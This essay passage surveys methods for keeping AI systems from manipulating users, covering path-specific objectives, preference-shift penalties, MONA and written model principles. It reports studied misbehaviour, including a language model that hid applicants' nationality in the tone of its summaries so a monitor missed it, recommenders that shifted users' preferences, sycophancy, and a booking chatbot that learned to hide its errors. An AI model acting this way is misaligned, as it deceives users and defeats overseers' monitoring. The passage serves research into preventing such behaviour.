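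Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary optimizer shoves the person into the river and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues instead score every plan as if the person stayed on the path, so shoving gains nothing and the robot goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way, because the method still lets it respond to changes that it has no incentive to cause.

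The same idea fits the earlier model of a worker, in which her state s and the message a determine her output f(s, a). On day t, the system maximizes

f(s_t, a_t) + f(s\*_(t+1), a_(t+1)) + … + f(s\*_T, a_T)

Each s\* is the state she would have reached if the system had sent only a default message, such as a plain reminder. The message's direct effects still count, but its effect on her later state no longer does.

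This solves one of the earlier worked examples but makes another worse. The system no longer gains from sending the message that plays on her fear of falling behind, because the message's whole benefit came from her growing anxiety. But pressure still adds 3 more tasks a day than information does, and the new objective doesn't count the motivation she loses from it. The system therefore pressures her every day, even with a 30-day horizon, and gets 205 tasks instead of 360.

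Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only for delicate states that are "stable", meaning that side effects nobody aimed for are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand influence from many directions. Evidence about crowding out suggests that a worker's enjoyment of her job is often not stable.

The method was tested on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. Recommenders were chosen for copying based on their accuracy, calculated as if users' interests had not responded to the recommendations. Interests then drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Some drift remained because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat.

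Designers also have to decide what counts as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but not their loyalty, reasoning that a site may earn loyalty through good service. But a companion app can also win loyalty by making users feel guilty, and this objective would fully reward it for doing so.

The method's greatest weakness is that designers must estimate what a patient would do next week if the app had sent today's message but her motivation had developed as though it hadn't. That situation never occurs, and beyond a single step, experiments alone can't measure what she would do. Designers therefore need a causal model of the person, and the quality of the objective depends on the accuracy of that model.

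### Penalties for shifting preferences

Path-specific objectives give a system no incentive to cause or prevent changes in a person, while a penalty discourages it from causing them. In the example of the pressured worker, a penalty worth more than 3 tasks for each unit of motivation lost would stop even a system that plans only one day ahead from pressuring the worker.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, developed a method of this kind for feeds. They describe a user's preferences at time t by a list of numbers u_t, and the item she picks by another list, x_t. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the item's value to her. The recommender's score for that moment is

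u_t·x_t + ν_1 (u_0·x_t) + ν_2 (u\*_t·x_t)

u_0 stands for her preferences at the start, and u\*_t for the preferences she would have developed with random recommendations, which the researchers use as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The weights ν_1 and ν_2 determine how much these two sets of preferences count alongside her current ones. If both weights are 1, a furious political video worth 8 to the person she has become, −2 to the person she was and −1 to the person she would have been scores 5. A cooking video worth 5, 5 and 4 scores higher, with a total of 14.

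A company can't observe these preferences directly. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a neural network on records of what users saw and what they picked, and use it to simulate how preferences would develop under a new recommender. The method requires an assumption about how preferences affect choices. In their experiments, simulated users were more likely to pick items they valued more.

The table shows the average value that each trained recommender provided in simulation, judged by the three versions of each user.

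| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| One-step horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender changed users' preferences so that they valued content they would originally have found worthless. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%. Few companies would consider that loss slight, as Carroll and colleagues do.

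Those results assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers trained and evaluated the recommenders with their learned model instead, the penalized system still ranked above the unpenalized one. But the model overestimated the unpenalized system's value, as measured by the preferences users would have had under random recommendations. It estimated 1.48, when the true figure was −1.83. A model of the person may therefore be least reliable for the system it is meant to detect.

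The researchers also designed the simulation so that manipulation would be advantageous, and they based the users' psychology on an economic theory. Real people change for reasons that the simulation leaves out, such as new beliefs about the world.

Even an accurate penalty for changing people's preferences discourages good changes as well as bad ones. Someone who discovers chess through a feed has moved away from her initial preferences, and so has someone who discovers a conspiracy theory. Tying a system to a person's initial preferences can also hold him back. In the paper on changing preferences by Carroll and colleagues, for example, Charlie's therapy chatbot keeps encouraging the unhealthy patterns of thought he approved of at first.

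### A short horizon with an overseer

Shortening the horizon removes the incentive for slow manipulation, but also for useful long-term help. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the help. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximize the reward now plus all expected later rewards. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

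ordinary training: r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

MONA: r_t + A_t

The approval A_t is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer, who can be a person or another model, must make this estimate without seeing the outcome. An AI fitness coach trained this way could still suggest a dull exercise that takes a month to show results, if the overseer understands why it helps. It would have no incentive to make a client dependent in week one so that she buys more sessions in week ten.

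The researchers tested this on loan applications. A language model first summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same income and expenses favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. A monitor that searched for mentions of nationality missed this. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality, because MONA did not reward the summary based on the later decision.

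MONA doesn't help when manipulation is rewarded immediately. Farquhar and colleagues say it cannot solve sycophancy, since a flattering reply gets a thumbs-up in a single step. A fear-of-missing-out message after a user says goodbye would work just as well for a chatbot that optimizes only for an immediate reply. Under MONA, a model also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about what an action will achieve.

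Whether training encourages gradual manipulation depends on what counts as a step. If each reply is a step, training gives no incentive to build up a guilt trip over ten messages. If the whole conversation is one step, training does give that incentive, and the overseer has to notice the guilt trip. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps as large as the overseer can accurately judge.

MONA conflicts with hindsight ratings over whether ratings should depend on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based MONA's approval on the results of letting a fixed copy of the model decide on the loan, the hidden signals came back. They conclude that ratings should not depend on outcomes, whereas Liang and colleagues want them to. For today's chatbots the hindsight method seems more useful, because most of the emotional manipulation that researchers have documented works immediately. Farquhar and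 colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and designed it for later ones whose plans people can't follow.

### Limits on messages and data

Limiting what a system can do is often simpler than changing what it has reason to do, as all these methods do. In their paper on defining manipulation, Carroll and colleagues list such limits as a way to remove an incentive altogether, while training a system to ignore its influence only hides the incentive from it.

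DIAMANTE's algorithm could choose only from a list of text messages that reviewers had vetted, so it couldn't have learned to plead or threaten. This protection relies on the reviewers' common sense and needs no other model of the patient. But it doesn't cover timing. The adversary in the choice game steered people by timing alone, so reviewers would also need to limit how often and when an app may send each message.

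Requiring messages to be true would have blocked the diabetes app's imaginary walking group. Software can enforce this rule for claims that can be checked against a database, such as a step count or a price. The rule can't do much about "Please don't leave", which makes no factual claim. True statements can also mislead by selection. If an app compares a patient with others only on days when she is ahead, it makes only true statements, but she will come to overestimate how she is doing.

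Developers can also make targeting harder by withholding information about people's weaknesses, such as loneliness or a diagnosis. The chatbots that Li and colleagues tested were less honest with users when they had information that those users were lonely. But a chatbot can infer a lot from the conversation itself, as Williams and Carroll's models did when they weren't told who was gullible. Withholding information can also lead to harmful advice, because a chatbot without a user's history might suggest that someone recovering from alcoholism celebrate in a bar.

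An open-ended chatbot would lose most of its usefulness if it could send only approved messages. But a coaching app, a driver's app or a notification system needs perhaps a few dozen sentences, so developers have little excuse for not reviewing them.

### Training on written principles

Companies that sell open-ended chatbots rely more on written principles. In one common method, constitutional AI, a language model produces training data for the chatbot by judging or revising replies according to these principles. Training then depends less on the approval of users or raters.

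In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec, its published principles, around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI's warnings that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need it, and that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. The model should therefore consider how a user might feel on reflection, for example about sending an angry email, and raise the point with them. It should not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. This comes close to defining manipulation by what a person would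 endorse, and usefully adds that the chatbot should ask them.

Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. He also reports that the Spec's red lines haven't changed. A copy of the Spec on CSDN, a Chinese site for software developers, includes a commitment not to let OpenAI's models be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. That wording covers how people use a model, so it is less clear how it applies to a chatbot that flatters users because they reward it.

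In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic puts more weight on character than on rules. It says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, that is a warning sign of manipulation. Anthropic also wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend does them good, not out of compulsion.

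There is little evidence that such documents reduce manipulation. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Sharma and colleagues tested an Anthropic reward model and found that it did little to discourage disempowering replies. Wording can also backfire. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a judge told to value empathy and social harmony can make a chatbot more sycophantic. A principle like "be caring" may need to state that caring sometimes means disagreeing.

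### What "ruled out" could mean

A developer who claims to have ruled out manipulation might have a mathematical proof, such as those that come with the path-specific objective and MONA. These proofs show that, in a given causal diagram, the system has no incentive to control certain things, such as a person's later preferences. But they apply only to the diagram, which someone has to draw. If it includes preferences but leaves out mood, a system could still gain by making people anxious, even though the proof is valid. Carroll and colleagues point out in their paper on manipulation that it is often unclear where a person's beliefs end and her preferences begin, and a proof can't settle whether the diagram puts that boundary in the right place.

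The developer might instead mean that measured manipulation stays below some limit. This claim needs no theory of the mind, but it covers only what the test measures. If a perfect judge reads 10,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no manipulation, the true rate is very likely below 0.03%. A billion conversations could still include up to 300,000 manipulative ones, and these may all involve the same kind of vulnerable person.

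Finally, the claim might be that training no longer rewards manipulation. Removing those rewards is worthwhile because Carroll and colleagues expect rewards to cause a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn. But a model can still manipulate people because of habits it copied from novels. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee good behavior.

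No method can rule out influence altogether. A feed has to put some post first, and even random recommendations changed people in the simulations. A coaching app that stays silent also affects whether someone walks. In a paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order a burger. The assistant has to override either her earlier request or her current one. It can be open about the choice and remind her of what she said, but it can't avoid affecting what she eats.

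Developers can completely rule out only particular tactics, by making it impossible for a system to use them. For other tactics, they can reduce the system's incentive to use them and keep measuring whether it does.

### Whether to reward user reactions at all

Despite these limits, developers have good reasons not to drop hearts, thumbs-ups and return visits entirely as rewards. Users know things that no annotator does, such as whether the advice fit their situation. The people in *PRISM-X* rewarded tailored content more than flattery, so a developer who ignores such ratings loses a lot of useful information. Someone else's judgment would have to replace the users' ratings, and a company that decides what is good for people against their expressed wishes is paternalistic. Dropping reactions also wouldn't end the sycophancy that models learn from example conversations.

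The argument against training on user reactions is that a model can learn to exploit the few users who reward something other than good advice, even if most users reward good advice. Users who have come to believe something false may also rate the model highly. Reactions also become much less useful as a warning sign once the model is trained on them, as happened with the thumbs-ups in OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update.

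Rewarding an AI system for users' reactions seems defensible for code or travel bookings, where other checks can confirm that the work is right, provided those checks count for most of the reward. The case against it seems stronger to me for emotional support, relationships and health. Developers can still learn from reactions in those areas by having people investigate what went wrong when users are unhappy. But they shouldn't train directly on even the thumbs-downs, since that is how Williams and Carroll's booking chatbot learned to hide its errors.
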